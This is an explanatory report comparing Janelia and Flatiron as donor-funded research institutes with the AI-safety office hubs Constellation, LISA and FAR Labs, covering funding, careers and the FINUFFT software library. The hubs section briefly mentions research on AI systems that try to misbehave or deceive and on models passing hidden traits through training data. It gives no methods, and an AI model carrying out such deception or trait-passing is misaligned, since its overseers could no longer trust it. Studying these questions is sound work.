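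The foundation says that Flatiron's scientists don't need to apply for outside grants, but it has not announced a ban like Janelia's. A strict ban would be hard to combine with Flatiron's many joint posts, because a professor with a university lab usually needs grants to run it.

Those joint posts are the biggest difference. The foundation has described Flatiron's scientists as full-time employees, but it says on the same page that the leaders of the galaxy group also worked for Rutgers and Columbia. In 2017 many senior researchers had posts at NYU, Columbia, Princeton or Stony Brook, according to the Simons Foundation's *Gov. Andrew Cuomo Joins Jim and Marilyn Simons to Dedicate Flatiron Institute*. A more recent post, advertised in the Flatiron Institute's *Associate Research Scientist*, is split equally between the mathematics center and a tenure-track position at Cooper Union, a nearby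 college.

A joint post makes a limited term at Flatiron less risky, since the scientist may still have a university job when it ends. It also helps the institute hire professors unwilling to give up tenure. But someone on the tenure track at Cooper Union still has to satisfy a tenure committee, so half of that job is in the system the founders wanted scientists to escape. Janelia's group leaders work entirely outside that system for ten years, but then have to find a way back into it.

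| Rule | Janelia, 2025–26 | Flatiron, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | New leaders get two scientists, then four | No stated cap; centers have a planned size |
| Independent posts | Five years, then up to five more | Up to six years as an associate, then possibly a post with no end date |
| Outside grants | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Not needed; no stated ban |
| University posts | Leaders have no teaching duties | Joint posts are common |
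| Life of a subject | 15 years planned; both areas closing early | No end date for centers; ten years for initiatives |
| Choice of subject | HHMI's leaders, once through an open competition | The founders and center directors |
| Shared technical staff | Project teams and shared facilities | Computing core, plus software staff in the centers |

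## Flatiron's scientific software and the engineers who maintain it

Flatiron's founders wanted programmers who would stay, and they started with a small group. The Scientific Computing Core had nine engineers and data scientists in 2019 and 14 by 2021, in an institute of about 200 people, according to the Simons Foundation's *Computation Opens New Doors for Science*. Flatiron's centers also have their own programmers, and much of the institute's best-known code comes from them and from scientists who program.

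### How engineers and scientists divide the work

Sometimes an engineer joins a research group. Pat Gunn of the computing core spent about half his time with Dmitri Chklovskii's group, which was mapping the brain of a tiny wasp with 7,400 neurons. The group used several programs that were not designed to work together. Gunn connected them so a researcher could look at the computer's tracing of a neuron while correcting it.

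Other researchers only need advice, and some don't know they need it. When the core's engineers see a program behaving oddly on the institute's computers, they go to its author and offer to look at the code. Nick Carriero, one of the core's two directors, says they suggest modest changes and don't ask anyone to rewrite a program in a newer language. Shy Genel, an astrophysicist at Flatiron, says the engineers helped him split his galaxy simulations across thousands of processors, which cut the running time from years to months. He was praising colleagues in an article their employer published, but the gain is large and easy to check.

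Greengard says the core's engineers speed up methods that scientists already use, and don't usually put a problem aside for two years to look for a better method, as the mathematicians at his center do. His mathematics center also releases software, according to slides from the Flatiron Institute.

Scientists, rather than a committee, seem to decide what Flatiron builds. They started or brought in each of the five codes described below, and the institute then paid people to work on them. The person who chooses a project therefore understands the science and usually needs the result. But Flatiron is unlikely to build a tool that many outside labs want if nobody at the institute cares about it.

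### How FINUFFT works

Jeremy Magland and Alex Barnett began FINUFFT at Flatiron in early 2017. It is a library, which means that other programs call it to do one job. Its most common job is to compute sums of the form

*f*ₖ = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ exp(i *k* *x*ⱼ).

Each data point *j* has a position *x*ⱼ and a strength *c*ⱼ. The result *f*ₖ measures how strongly the data contain a wave that repeats *k* times over a length of 2π. When the points are evenly spaced, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a standard algorithm from the 1960s, computes all the *f*ₖ quickly. It doesn't work on unevenly spaced points, which many instruments produce. MRI scanners often take measurements along spirals or spokes, and a telescope can record a star only on clear nights.

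A program can always add up the terms one by one, but with *M* points and *N* frequencies it has to compute *MN* of them. Barnett, Magland and af Klinteberg (2018), in *A parallel non-uniform fast Fourier transform library*, describe a faster method that gives an approximate answer to whatever accuracy the user requests. In one dimension it has three steps:

1. **Spread.** The program sets up an evenly spaced grid with about 2*N* points. It replaces each data point with a narrow bump, called the kernel, and adds the height of the bump to the few grid points underneath it.
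2. **Transform.** It runs an ordinary FFT on the grid.
3. **Correct.** It keeps the *N* frequencies the user wants and multiplies each by a known factor to undo the effect of the bumps.

The correction works because spreading every point with the same bump multiplies each frequency by a fixed number that depends only on the bump's shape. The error arises because, on a grid of *n* points, a wave that repeats *k* times and one that repeats *k* + *n* times have the same value at every grid point, so the FFT cannot distinguish them. A smooth bump contains very little of the high-frequency waves, which keeps the error small, but it has to be wide, so it touches more grid points and takes longer to add.

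Barnett and colleagues chose the bump

φ(*z*) = exp(β(√(1 − *z*²) − 1)) for *z* between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere.

The bump's width *w*, counted in grid points, is one more than the number of correct digits the user wants, and β is 2.30*w*. For 12 digits, this bump needs a width of 13, while an older method that uses a bell curve needs 24. In three dimensions each data point touches *w*³ grid points, so the narrower bump reduces the work from 13,824 additions per point to 2,197. The Kaiser–Bessel function, an earlier bump, is just as narrow but takes longer to compute. Barnett (2020) proved in *Aliasing error of the exp(β√(1-z²)) kernel in the nonuniform fast Fourier transform* that the new bump's error shrinks almost as fast as the Kaiser–Bessel function's as the width grows.

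### A small example

Take one data point at *x* = 1 with strength 1 and another at *x* = 2.5 with strength 2. Suppose the user wants the four frequencies from *k* = −2 to 1, with an error of about 1%. Two correct digits call for a bump three grid points wide, with β = 6.9. The grid has eight points, which are π/4 apart. Spreading gives:

| Grid position | 0 | 0.785 | 1.571 | 2.356 | 3.142 | Other three |
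|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the point at 1 | 0.0387 | 0.8910 | 0.4215 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the point at 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1401 | 1.8994 | 0.6571 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0387 | 0.8910 | 0.5616 | 1.8994 | 0.6571 | 0 |

For *k* = 1, the FFT of the totals is −1.332 + 2.535i. The correction factor is 2 / (3 × 0.8304) = 0.8028, where 3 is the bump's width and 0.8304 is its Fourier transform at that frequency. Multiplying gives −1.069 + 2.035i. The exact sum is −1.062 + 2.038i, so the error is about 0.3%, well inside the 1% the user requested.

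The method is useful when there are many data points, though direct summation is much easier with two. Barnett and colleagues ran a three-dimensional test with 300 million points and 256³ (about 17 million) frequencies on a desktop machine with 12 processor cores. Direct summation would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms, taking almost six days at ten billion terms a second. With a requested accuracy of one part in a million, the bump is seven grid points wide in each direction, so each data point touches 343 grid points. That requires about 10¹¹ additions, and the FFT takes only a few billion more operations. FINUFFT finished in 14.6 seconds, with an error of 1.4 parts in a million.

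### Speed and accuracy against other libraries

In the same test, NFFT, an established library, took 238 seconds. Computing its bumps in advance cut the run to 125 seconds, but the preparation took more than a minute and NFFT used almost eight times as much extra memory as FINUFFT. The points in this test cluster near the center. NFFT gives each processor thread an equal slice of the grid, so the few threads with crowded slices keep working after the rest have finished. FINUFFT sorts the points into batches of at most 10,000, which keeps all the threads busy.

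The advantage is smaller on other problems. In one dimension, NFFT was about twice as fast as FINUFFT at this kind of sum, excluding NFFT's preparation time. The FINUFFT developers ran all these comparisons themselves and chose problems in which spreading takes most of the time, to measure their own contribution rather than the speed of the FFT. They also put the test code online, so rivals can check the results.

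On random data, the actual error closely followed the requested accuracy. For ten million points in one dimension, rounding errors limit accuracy to about nine digits, and the other libraries the developers tested had much the same limit. They do not promise the requested accuracy for every set of points, and they advise users to check their own data.

Shih, Wright and colleagues (2021) rewrote the method for graphics processors (GPUs) as *cuFINUFFT*. It was typically four to ten times as fast as FINUFFT running on 28 processor threads. At first it could not handle one-dimensional problems or problems in which both the points and the frequencies are unevenly spaced.

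### Releases, tests and user questions

Engineers have to keep a software library working as computers, compilers and programming languages change. FINUFFT's users work in C, Fortran, MATLAB, Octave, Python and Julia. According to FINUFFT's *Developer notes*, anyone who adds an option has to edit the files for several of these languages as well as the manual. The version number appears in eight files, which the developers update by hand because they decided a script was "not worth the hassle". Automated tests run the code on Linux, macOS and Windows, but developers have to test the Julia version and the single-threaded build themselves.

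Anyone can report a problem or propose a change on GitHub, where the developers keep the code. By early 2025, 59 people had reported problems or asked questions there and 21 had proposed changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *flatironinstitute / finufft issue stats*. The developers took four months on average to close a question. The average was about one month for questions from the latest year, but this overstates the improvement because the hardest recent questions were probably still open.

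Most of the upkeep would not make a paper. Marco Barbone, with help from Libin Lu, spent "many weeks" making the spreading step up to 80% faster for a 2024 release, according to FINUFFT's *Changelog*. In 2025 Lu, Barbone and Barnett found a mistake that had been in the GPU code since 2019. When a data point fell almost exactly on a grid point, the program could read one value too many and return a less accurate answer or nonsense. The mistake came to light only after Barbone added a new type of transform that put points on the grid more often. The developers thought it had affected few recent results and explained the problem in the release notes.

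New releases can also make work for users. Version 2.0 of FINUFFT, released in 2020, changed so much that people who called the library from Python or Fortran had to alter their own programs. The developers judged this necessary for the library's future and listed every incompatible change.

In March 2026 the developers replaced the bump that had given the original paper its title. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that a different curve, the prolate spheroidal wave function, is best by one standard measure, but it is hard to compute accurately. In 2018 Barnett and colleagues were already approximating their own bump with a series of polynomials, and they pointed out that the same method would make any bump equally fast. By 2026 this had removed the main reason to keep the simpler formula, and version 2.5 switched to the prolate function for ordinary processors, according to FINUFFT's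 *Releases*. Five weeks later the developers issued a patch, partly because the new code was unsafe for programs that run several calculations at once.

### Who gets the credit

Barnett and Magland of Flatiron wrote the 2018 paper with Ludvig af Klinteberg, who was then at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Shih and colleagues came from New York University (NYU), Princeton, the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Flatiron. The people who write a new method are named on its paper, but Barbone and Lu, who did much of the later work, are not named on either of these papers.

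The developers deal with this partly by recording contributions elsewhere. They put a name beside most changes in the changelog. In FINUFFT's *Acknowledgments* they name Barnett as the main developer and list what each of the others did, from speeding up the spreading step to fixing the Windows build. A later version of the list includes "user support" among Lu's contributions. This is a fairer record than an author list, but scientists who use FINUFFT normally cite the paper, so the citations go to the three people named on it in 2018.

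Engineers sometimes share authorship. Gunn is the third of 14 authors on the 2019 paper about CaImAn, a package for analyzing films of the brain.

### Who uses it

SMILI, a program that reconstructs images of black holes from radio-telescope data, relies on FINUFFT, according to a talk on the Flatiron Institute website. So does nifty-ls, which looks for regular rhythms in measurements taken at irregular times. The Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Software*, a catalog of the institute's programs, describes nifty-ls as ten times faster than the method in Astropy, the standard Python package for astronomy, and many digits more accurate. Mathematicians chose the GPU version of FINUFFT for *Computing weak distance between the 2-sphere and its nonsmooth approximations* (2023) after comparing the two general-purpose GPU libraries then available. Their program ran in 0.94 seconds on a GPU and 5.06 seconds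 on an ordinary processor.

Citations miss some of this use. An astronomer can run nifty-ls from inside Astropy, and may cite Astropy without ever hearing of FINUFFT.

Outsiders also improve the code. Martin Reinecke of the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics in Germany reorganized much of its core and contributed his own FFT, which makes that step up to three times as fast in two and three dimensions. Flatiron gets his work for free, but its staff still have to review and integrate it.

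### When the main author leaves

The GPU version is a good test of what Flatiron's founders hoped to achieve, because it depended at first on one main author, Melody Shih, who was at NYU when she started it. After version 1.2 in February 2021, the next release came in June 2023, and it is the last in which the developers credit her with a change.

Robert Blackwell of Flatiron then led the work of merging her code into the main library, with help from Joakim Andén of KTH, one of her co-authors. They published the combined version in December 2023. The developers issued eight releases between then and April 2026, a period as long as the earlier gap. In that time Barbone made the GPU code much faster and added the missing type of transform, and Lu did most of the work that lets MATLAB users run it on a GPU. The code survived its author's departure because people who already understood the method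 were paid to maintain it.

The library still depends heavily on Barnett, who was its main developer from the start and whose name was on the manual in June 2026. Lu and Barbone know the code well enough to maintain it without him, but might struggle to replace him as the mathematician who decides which changes are sound.

CaImAn went through a similar change. It turns films of glowing calcium sensors, such as those Janelia's GENIE team makes, into a record of when each nerve cell was active. Andrea Giovannucci and Eftychios Pnevmatikakis led its development at Flatiron, and both later left. Gunn, who had worked on the package with them, kept releasing new versions. Chklovskii, a co-author, told the foundation that hundreds of labs use CaImAn and that it became one of the leading packages of its kind because the computing core supported it. In August 2026 the package was still in the foundation's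 catalog, which doesn't list maintainers.

### Codes that came with the people Flatiron hired

FINUFFT and CaImAn began at Flatiron, but three other well-known codes came with scientists who joined the institute.

TRIQS is a toolbox for physicists who study how large numbers of electrons interact in a material. Olivier Parcollet and Michel Ferrero started it in France, and Parcollet later moved to Flatiron's quantum physics center, which also hired Nils Wentzell to continue developing TRIQS. Large TRIQS calculations need a supercomputer. Wentzell says the computing core made the software run better on big machines and made it easier to install by bundling it with the other libraries it requires. The core's engineers also help train new users.

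A full description of many interacting particles needs an impossibly large table of numbers, so physicists break it into a network of smaller tables, called tensors, and draw the network as a diagram. ITensor lets them write code that follows the diagram. Miles Stoudenmire started ITensor with Steven White at the University of California, Irvine, and brought it to Flatiron, where Dylan Simon of the computing core helped it run more smoothly and set up reports on its speed. In 2026 the quantum physics center was still answering users' questions about ITensor and working to add newer methods.

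Stan is a language for statistics. The user writes a model of how the data came about, and Stan uses the data to estimate the model's unknown quantities and how uncertain those estimates are. Andrew Gelman's group at Columbia released it in 2012, and Bob Carpenter, one of its main authors, later joined Flatiron's mathematics center. Developers at many institutions maintain Stan, and people in medicine, finance, sports and many sciences use it. The foundation's catalog also includes BridgeStan, which lets other programs work directly with a Stan model, and Stan Playground, which lets people run models in a web browser without installing anything.

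| Code | Where it began | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|
| FINUFFT | Flatiron, 2017 | Barnett, Barbone, Lu and outside contributors |
| CaImAn | Flatiron | Gunn, after the two lead authors left |
| TRIQS | France | The quantum physics center, including Wentzell, with collaborators elsewhere |
| ITensor | University of California, Irvine | The quantum physics center |
| Stan | Columbia | Developers at many institutions, including Flatiron |

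Flatiron did not invent TRIQS, ITensor or Stan, and Stan would probably have continued without it because it already had many developers. The institute's contribution is clearest for TRIQS and ITensor, where it gave the developers of a specialized code long-term jobs and engineering help. Hiring the developer of a successful code is also less risky than starting a new code, because the institute already knows that people use it.

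### What coding agents have changed

By 2026 many scientists were using AI coding agents, programs that write and edit software from a person's description. That weakens one of the founders' arguments, since a neuroscientist who can't write a program may now be able to get one in an afternoon. The Research Software Alliance's *Research Software Engineers in the Age of GenAI: Same Value, Changing Practice* (2026) acknowledges that researchers can now try out ideas faster and more freely, but concludes that they still need research software engineers, whose work is changing. Those engineers have an obvious interest in this conclusion.

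The best evidence so far comes from people who used agents on existing research software. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) collects case studies in genomics and other fields, with comments from the people who did the work. In one, agents made a program that simulates genetic data run in about 31% less time without changing its output, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. OpenAI also estimates that agents could save about 650 hours of maintenance a year on NumPy, the basic Python package for numerical work. That estimate is rough, and OpenAI sells coding agents, but saving about a third of one engineer's year is plausible.

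Agents are good at the chores that take up much of FINUFFT's changelog, such as packaging, installation and translating an interface into another language. It is harder to know whether a rewritten program is still correct. Tests can show only that the output has not changed on the cases they include, and FINUFFT's tests missed the mistake in its GPU code for about six years. *Scientific Software in the Age of Vibe Coding* (2026), which draws on surveys and focus groups of scientific programmers, warns that the spread of AI tools will strain the ways scientists check their software.

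Agents also make more work for the people who maintain popular packages. A contributor to SciPy, another widely used Python library, wrote in *AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md addition to SciPy repository* that it was becoming very common to receive changes written by AI, and proposed adding instructions for agents to the repository. Scientific Python, a community that supports such packages, offers maintainers model rules. Under one version, for projects with little time for review, contributors must open a discussion before they submit AI-written code, and agents may not contribute on their own.

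Easy rewrites could also split a program's users among several versions that nobody has promised to maintain. OpenAI's report acknowledges that it is unclear who would be responsible for such software, and recommends working with the existing maintainers where possible. This is possible for FINUFFT, which has Barnett, Lu and Barbone to judge a proposed change, but many programs that began as the code behind a single paper have no maintainer.

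## Constellation, LISA and FAR Labs as shared offices for alignment researchers

Barnett, Lu and Barbone can maintain FINUFFT for years because the Simons Foundation pays them to. Alignment researchers outside the AI companies seldom have such an employer. Many work for nonprofits with a handful of staff, or alone on a short grant. Donors have helped pay for Constellation, FAR Labs and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), where these researchers can at least share office space.

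### Constellation

Constellation is the largest of the three. It began as a project of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to misbehave. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a major funder of AI safety, recommended a $3 million grant for the office. People from about 20 organizations worked there at the time, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Constellation has since become an independent nonprofit, and the foundation has given it another $3.2 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support*.

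By 2026 more than 200 people from dozens of nonprofits, universities, AI companies, governments and other organizations were using Constellation's office each week, according to its *Expression of Interest*. Constellation says hundreds more visit for shorter periods each year. Constellation had 49 employees in June 2026, according to Built In LA's *Constellation Institute*. Its website lists program managers, event organizers, operations coordinators and an executive chef, but nobody with the title of scientist or research engineer.

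Most people at Constellation get their salary elsewhere, but a few programs pay people directly. The largest is the Astra Fellowship, which pairs newer researchers with senior advisers. In 2026 it lasted five months and paid $8,400 a month plus a research budget of about $15,000 a month, or about $117,000 per fellow in total, according to *Astra Fellowship*. Established researchers can apply for a visiting fellowship of three to six months, and in summer 2026 Constellation added a three-month residency for generalists, people who help the field in ways other than research. Its incubator gives new organizations office space and operational help. Constellation selects which other teams get access and doesn't advertise a price for a desk.

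In 2026 Nicole Ross was Constellation's interim chief executive. She had led its convening team, which runs its events, and had earlier worked at Coefficient Giving. According to Constellation, its director of convening was also interim.

### LISA

LISA opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues explain in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that London had offices of all the major AI companies, a government interested in AI safety and easier visas than the United States. It also had many capable people who could not or would not move to California, but no place for them to work together.

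The first residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Training programs also use the office. ARENA teaches the programming skills needed for alignment research. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, runs an extension there for graduates of its main program. LISA says that by early 2025 its individual researchers had ties to more than 50 other organizations and universities.

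People who mainly work elsewhere can become visiting members and reserve a desk when they need one. Organizations apply as a group and can book private offices, according to LISA's *Membership overview*. LISA's founders said they would choose members for their commitment to its mission, their research ability and their "cultural fit", with advice from a board made up mostly of leaders of resident organizations.

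In 2025 a hot desk (an unassigned desk) at LISA cost £30 a day or £450 a month, according to LISA's *Hot desk*. LISA may charge less to people who can't afford these rates, and it hosts a limited number of short-term visitors for free. Fees like these don't pay for much. Early in 2025 LISA advertised for its first chief executive at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000, about what 18 to 23 people would pay for a year of hot desks at the monthly rate. Until then, an operations director and a research director had run the office, with a full-time staff of five.

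Open Philanthropy has covered much of the gap. Its general support grants to LISA grew from $237,000 to about $739,000 in July 2024 and $1.65 million in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support* and Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. A separate two-year grant for the office, described in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space*, brings the total to about $3.4 million.

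Soon after LISA opened, its founders were planning to move to a larger office. In 2026 the charity's address was 25 Holywell Row, near Old Street, according to Open Charities' *Safe Ai London Ltd*.

### FAR Labs

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches how AI systems fail, opened FAR Labs in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. About six months later it had 30 members, mostly from four organizations, and was aiming for 40 to 50, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. At the end of 2023 its residents were FAR.AI, AI Impacts, MATS and several independent researchers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). By October 2025 it had reached its target, with more than 40 people, according to FAR.AI's job advertisement *Co-working Space Manager*.

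FAR Labs comes closest to covering its own costs. Members' dues cover the office's daily costs, while grants pay for programs, workshops and outside visitors. In 2023 it ran at cost or a slight loss. According to *Programs*, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and FAR.AI prices longer memberships to cover its costs. Members must be working on AI safety or something that supports it, such as advocacy or fundraising, and FAR.AI prefers organizations to individuals. Members get lunch and dinner every day, meeting rooms and a space for 50-person events.

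### How a shared office is supposed to help

Fox and colleagues explain the reasoning in most detail. They think alignment research loses people just after training, when those who did well in MATS or a relevant PhD find that there are few jobs. The obvious alternative is to work alone, but they think this makes people less productive because nobody challenges their ideas or helps when they get stuck.

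Suppose two people finish a MATS project in London and want to continue it. At LISA's 2025 prices they can rent two hot desks for £900 a month instead of signing a lease. When one of them can't get a software package to work, an engineer at the next table who has already solved the problem saves them a day's work in a ten-minute conversation. They both go to the lunchtime talks and meet a third person, who joins the project. When they invite a well-known researcher to speak, the researcher has more reason to accept because the audience will be the whole building.

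Each of these gains depends on other researchers already being there, so a hub has to reach a certain size before it is much use. Constellation's *Head of Programs* contrasts its office with a conference, where people meet for a few days and leave, and says trust and collaboration grow when people see each other week after week.

LISA's founders also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives grants for a new group that has no legal structure yet, and to formally employ researchers who had no employer. They planned research fellowships too, in which fellows would meet LISA's research director every two weeks and submit a progress report every three months. That would have made LISA a little like a campus, but in early 2025 it still described the office as its main project.

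A hub of small organizations also fits Rubin's reasoning about small labs, since a team of four has to look outside itself for company and skills. All three hubs provide meals, as Max Perutz's canteen did. Studies of scientists elsewhere have found that people collaborate more with colleagues who sit nearby. But a hub gives its residents much less to share than Janelia does, and they still have to show their own results to their own funders.

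### The evidence so far

None of the three hubs seems to have published a survey of its members or a comparison with similar researchers who worked elsewhere. LISA's founders promised regular analysis of its residents' impact, but no results appear to be public. The operators' published evidence is mostly testimonials, with a few named papers and one figure on jobs.

Constellation says that some papers "only exist because their authors met at Constellation" and that others improved because people there shared expertise. It features four papers but doesn't say which ones would not exist without Constellation. One of them, *Subliminal Learning*, found that a language model can pass on traits to another model through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. Another, *Persona Vectors*, is about finding and controlling character traits inside a model. Both came out of the Anthropic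 Fellows Program, which Anthropic runs with support from Constellation's staff, so Anthropic did at least as much as the office to bring the authors together. Both papers might well have failed Rubin's deletion test, because Anthropic could have put its fellows in another building.

*Copy Suppression*, a paper on the internal workings of a language model, is an example of research done at LISA. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says two researchers he mentored through MATS used LISA as their office while working on it. He values the paper and is glad that LISA hosted them, but he doesn't claim they needed LISA to write it. Joseph Miller of FAR.AI describes a more specific benefit. While doing follow-up work on a paper, he could question one of its authors in person. The founders had this sort of help in mind, though email might have worked as well.

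Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that more than 80% of the first cohort moved into full-time roles at leading AI safety organizations. Its examples include Redwood Research, three AI companies and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. This is a good result, but Constellation chose the fellows for their promise, and some would have found such jobs anyway. The advertisement doesn't give the size of the cohort or the outcomes for applicants who narrowly missed a place.

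Open Philanthropy's grant pages contain a few sentences on what each hub does and how much money it got, but no results. The rising grants to LISA suggest that the foundation's staff were satisfied. Some of those staff had desks at Constellation, so they knew it well but were also judging an office they used.

### A hub and a campus side by side

| Question | Shared-office hub | Donor-run research campus |
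|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers? | Their own nonprofit, university, company or government; some live on grants | The philanthropy |
| Who chooses the research? | Each organization and its funders; the hub only chooses who gets in | Scientists, within subjects that the institute's leaders pick |
| Who owns the equipment and computing? | Each organization; the hub provides desks, rooms and internet | The institute |
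| Are there shared engineers? | None on Constellation's public staff list; neighbors help informally | Yes: Janelia's project teams, Flatiron's computing core |
| How long do people stay? | Days to weeks for visitors, three to six months for most fellows, years for some organizations | Two or three years for Flatiron's fellows, up to ten for Janelia's new group leaders, no end date for Flatiron's senior scientists |
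| Who bears the risk when a project fails? | The researchers, their organization and its funder | Mainly the institute, which goes on paying salaries until an appointment ends |

The lack of shared engineers at the hubs mainly limits what researchers can build. Someone at a hub may help a neighbor for ten minutes, but nobody's job is to spend six months turning a neighbor's prototype into a reliable tool. GENIE and FINUFFT both depended on people with that job. Astra's research budget can buy computing, but it ends with the fellowship, so it can't keep an engineering team together.

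Hubs are more flexible than Janelia, whose leaders had to settle the future of two whole research areas in one decision. If an organization at LISA runs out of money, it gives up its desks and another one moves in. A hub with 20 organizations also makes 20 separate bets, while Janelia has committed much of its campus to one species of fish. But a hub researcher whose project fails can lose her job, and nobody owes her two years of funding while she looks for another. That gives her good reason to choose projects that will show results before the grant ends.

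### One circle, one main funder and the AI companies

The three hubs draw on an overlapping group of people. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, is a trustee of LISA, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. So is Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of LISA and a leader of MATS, which has had space at both LISA and FAR Labs. Henry Sleight sat on LISA's first advisory board and now works for Constellation. Many in this group also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2026 LISA co-hosted a session for people returning from the movement's main conference, and more than 120 people signed up for a talk with Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

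Critics can reasonably worry that people who eat together every day will agree too much about which dangers matter. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says in a testimonial that talking to people at Constellation was "an essential part of how I formed my views" on how AI might cause harm and which research to prioritize. Constellation presents this as a benefit, but if hundreds of researchers form their views in the same place, a mistake common there could spread through much of the field.

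LISA's founders listed groupthink among their risks and said they would counter it by supporting many research programs and looking for humility and curiosity in applicants. The first measure is stronger, because Apollo and BlueDot do different work under different managers and neither can dictate the other's views. The second is weaker because LISA also planned to rely on references from MATS mentors, supervisors and employers, and its advisory board represents organizations that are already members. That screening will probably favor people who resemble the current members, however humble they are. More hubs would help a little. In 2025 GovAI, which researches AI policy, also tried offering desks at a new London office.

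Funding is just as concentrated. Open Philanthropy has given more than $6 million to Constellation and about $3.4 million to LISA. Under the name Coefficient Giving, it also provided $12 million for FAR.AI's separate program of grants to outside researchers. If it changed its priorities, as HHMI did at Janelia, Constellation and LISA would lose a large source of income at once. FAR Labs is the least exposed because dues cover its daily costs. But many organizations that pay dues to a hub depend on grants themselves, so a general fall in giving to AI safety would still affect FAR Labs. A campus with one donor would be no safer unless the donor gave it an endowment or a long contract.

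The third criticism concerns the hubs' ties to AI companies. Constellation's staff support OpenAI's fellowship as well as Anthropic's, and LISA's founders count moves to Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its successes. A skeptic would say that donors are paying to recruit and train staff for rich companies that could do it themselves. Researchers who hope for a job at a company may also be slower to criticize it, and they may choose questions that interest its managers. No one seems to have measured either effect at a hub.

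Fox and colleagues raise the objection themselves, asking whether the best researchers won't all "find jobs in industry instead". They answer that helping people get safety jobs at companies is part of their mission, and that LISA gives people somewhere to pursue the many lines of research that industry doesn't support. Safety jobs at companies are also useful because companies have the most advanced models, and their employees can tell outsiders which safety problems they are actually running into. But the two aims conflict, because a good hub introduces its residents to employers, and LISA can offer the people it would like to keep on neglected work a desk, meals and good company, but not a permanent salary.

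## Careers for staff scientists, engineers and fellows

Janelia and Flatiron both employ many people to do research for years without running a lab. Universities have few such jobs, although they train far more scientists than they can hire as professors. Like LISA, Janelia doesn't offer its researchers a permanent salary. According to Rubin and O'Shea, no HHMI post at any level is permanent or tenured.

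### More trainees than faculty posts

A university biology lab usually consists of a professor and a changing group of PhD students and postdocs, many of whom want a job like the professor's. A professor who trains 20 people over a career needs only one successor, so the system works only while universities keep growing quickly.

Faculty jobs haven't grown quickly enough. The Transmitter reports that the number of American graduate students in science and health fields rose from 285,770 in 1979 to 622,534 in 2022, while the number of postdocs more than tripled, from 17,034 to 54,415. Junior faculty jobs in the life sciences only about doubled, from 11,300 in 1981 to 22,400 in 2021. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different fields. The effect on careers is clearer in biology, where more than half of those who earned PhDs in 1973 had a tenure-track post within six years, compared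 with 15% three decades later, according to Offord's *Addressing Biomedical Science's PhD Problem*.

Bruce Alberts, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in Offord's article that demand for these scientists has not kept up with supply. Rubin and O'Shea make the same point, citing a 2014 article by Alberts and colleagues, and add that some trainees don't want the administrative work of running a lab.

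Professors have a financial reason to rely on postdocs instead of staff scientists. According to The Transmitter, a postdoc who stays an extra year or two in the hope of a better paper is an experienced researcher who costs about three-quarters as much as a staff scientist. A professor on a fixed grant will often choose the postdoc. A donor that pays every salary can decide to spend more to keep staff scientists and their skills.

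### Janelia's posts below group leader

In 2019, Janelia's 41 labs had 190 people, of whom about 95 were postdocs, 76 were scientific staff and 19 were PhD students. The project teams and shared facilities had roughly 120 more scientists, almost all of them staff, so staff made up more than half of the campus's scientists.

Three-quarters of the researchers on six-figure salaries were not group leaders. If all 41 group leaders earned that much, so did about 120 other people, around three in five of the staff. Many jobs other than group leader were therefore well paid by the standards of academic science.

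HHMI does not seem to have published a later breakdown, but its current rules probably move staff out of the labs. A new group leader gets two paid scientist positions for the first five years and four after that, so a long-term specialist would fill one of the first two. This gives her good reason to hire a postdoc instead and rely on the shared teams for everything else. Janelia lists 20 of these teams, from electron microscopy to scientific software.

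Much of the work in the shared teams is skilled service. In December 2025, HHMI advertised for a *Research Specialist II* to check whether gene edits had worked in samples from many projects. The post required a master's degree and at least five years in a shared facility, but no PhD. People who want more responsibility have a route into management. HHMI recently sought a leader for a team that analyzes biological images, and the post of *Associate Project Scientist Func E Worm*, on a project team that studies the worm *C. elegans*, requires a doctorate and can grow to include managing staff and a budget.

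A few posts come with scientific independence but no lab. An AI scientist may lead anything from a solo project to an effort across all of HHMI, according to HHMI's *AI Scientist*. Theory fellows are early-career researchers from subjects such as mathematics and physics who pursue their own ideas with a group leader as mentor. HHMI applies its 2026 publishing policy to AI scientists, theory fellows, project scientists, principal scientists and group leaders, so it evidently expects them to be responsible for papers of their own. The policy does not list postdocs, research specialists or engineers.

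### Flatiron's two ladders

Flatiron research fellowships last two years, with a possible third. According to the Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Research Fellow Opportunities*, the astrophysics center will judge applicants for fellowships starting in autumn 2027 on their past research, their proposed program, and how well that program fits the center's staff and projects, including whether it could connect groups or centers. Fellows direct their own research, whereas Janelia postdocs work on a group leader's program.

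The next step is associate research scientist, a post of up to six years. According to Flatiron Institute's *Careers*, associates may have had up to four years as a postdoc, and some also teach or help write grants at nearby universities. They can seek promotion to research scientist, an open-ended post that the institute treats as roughly equal to a tenured one. Senior research scientists run groups and report to the center's director.

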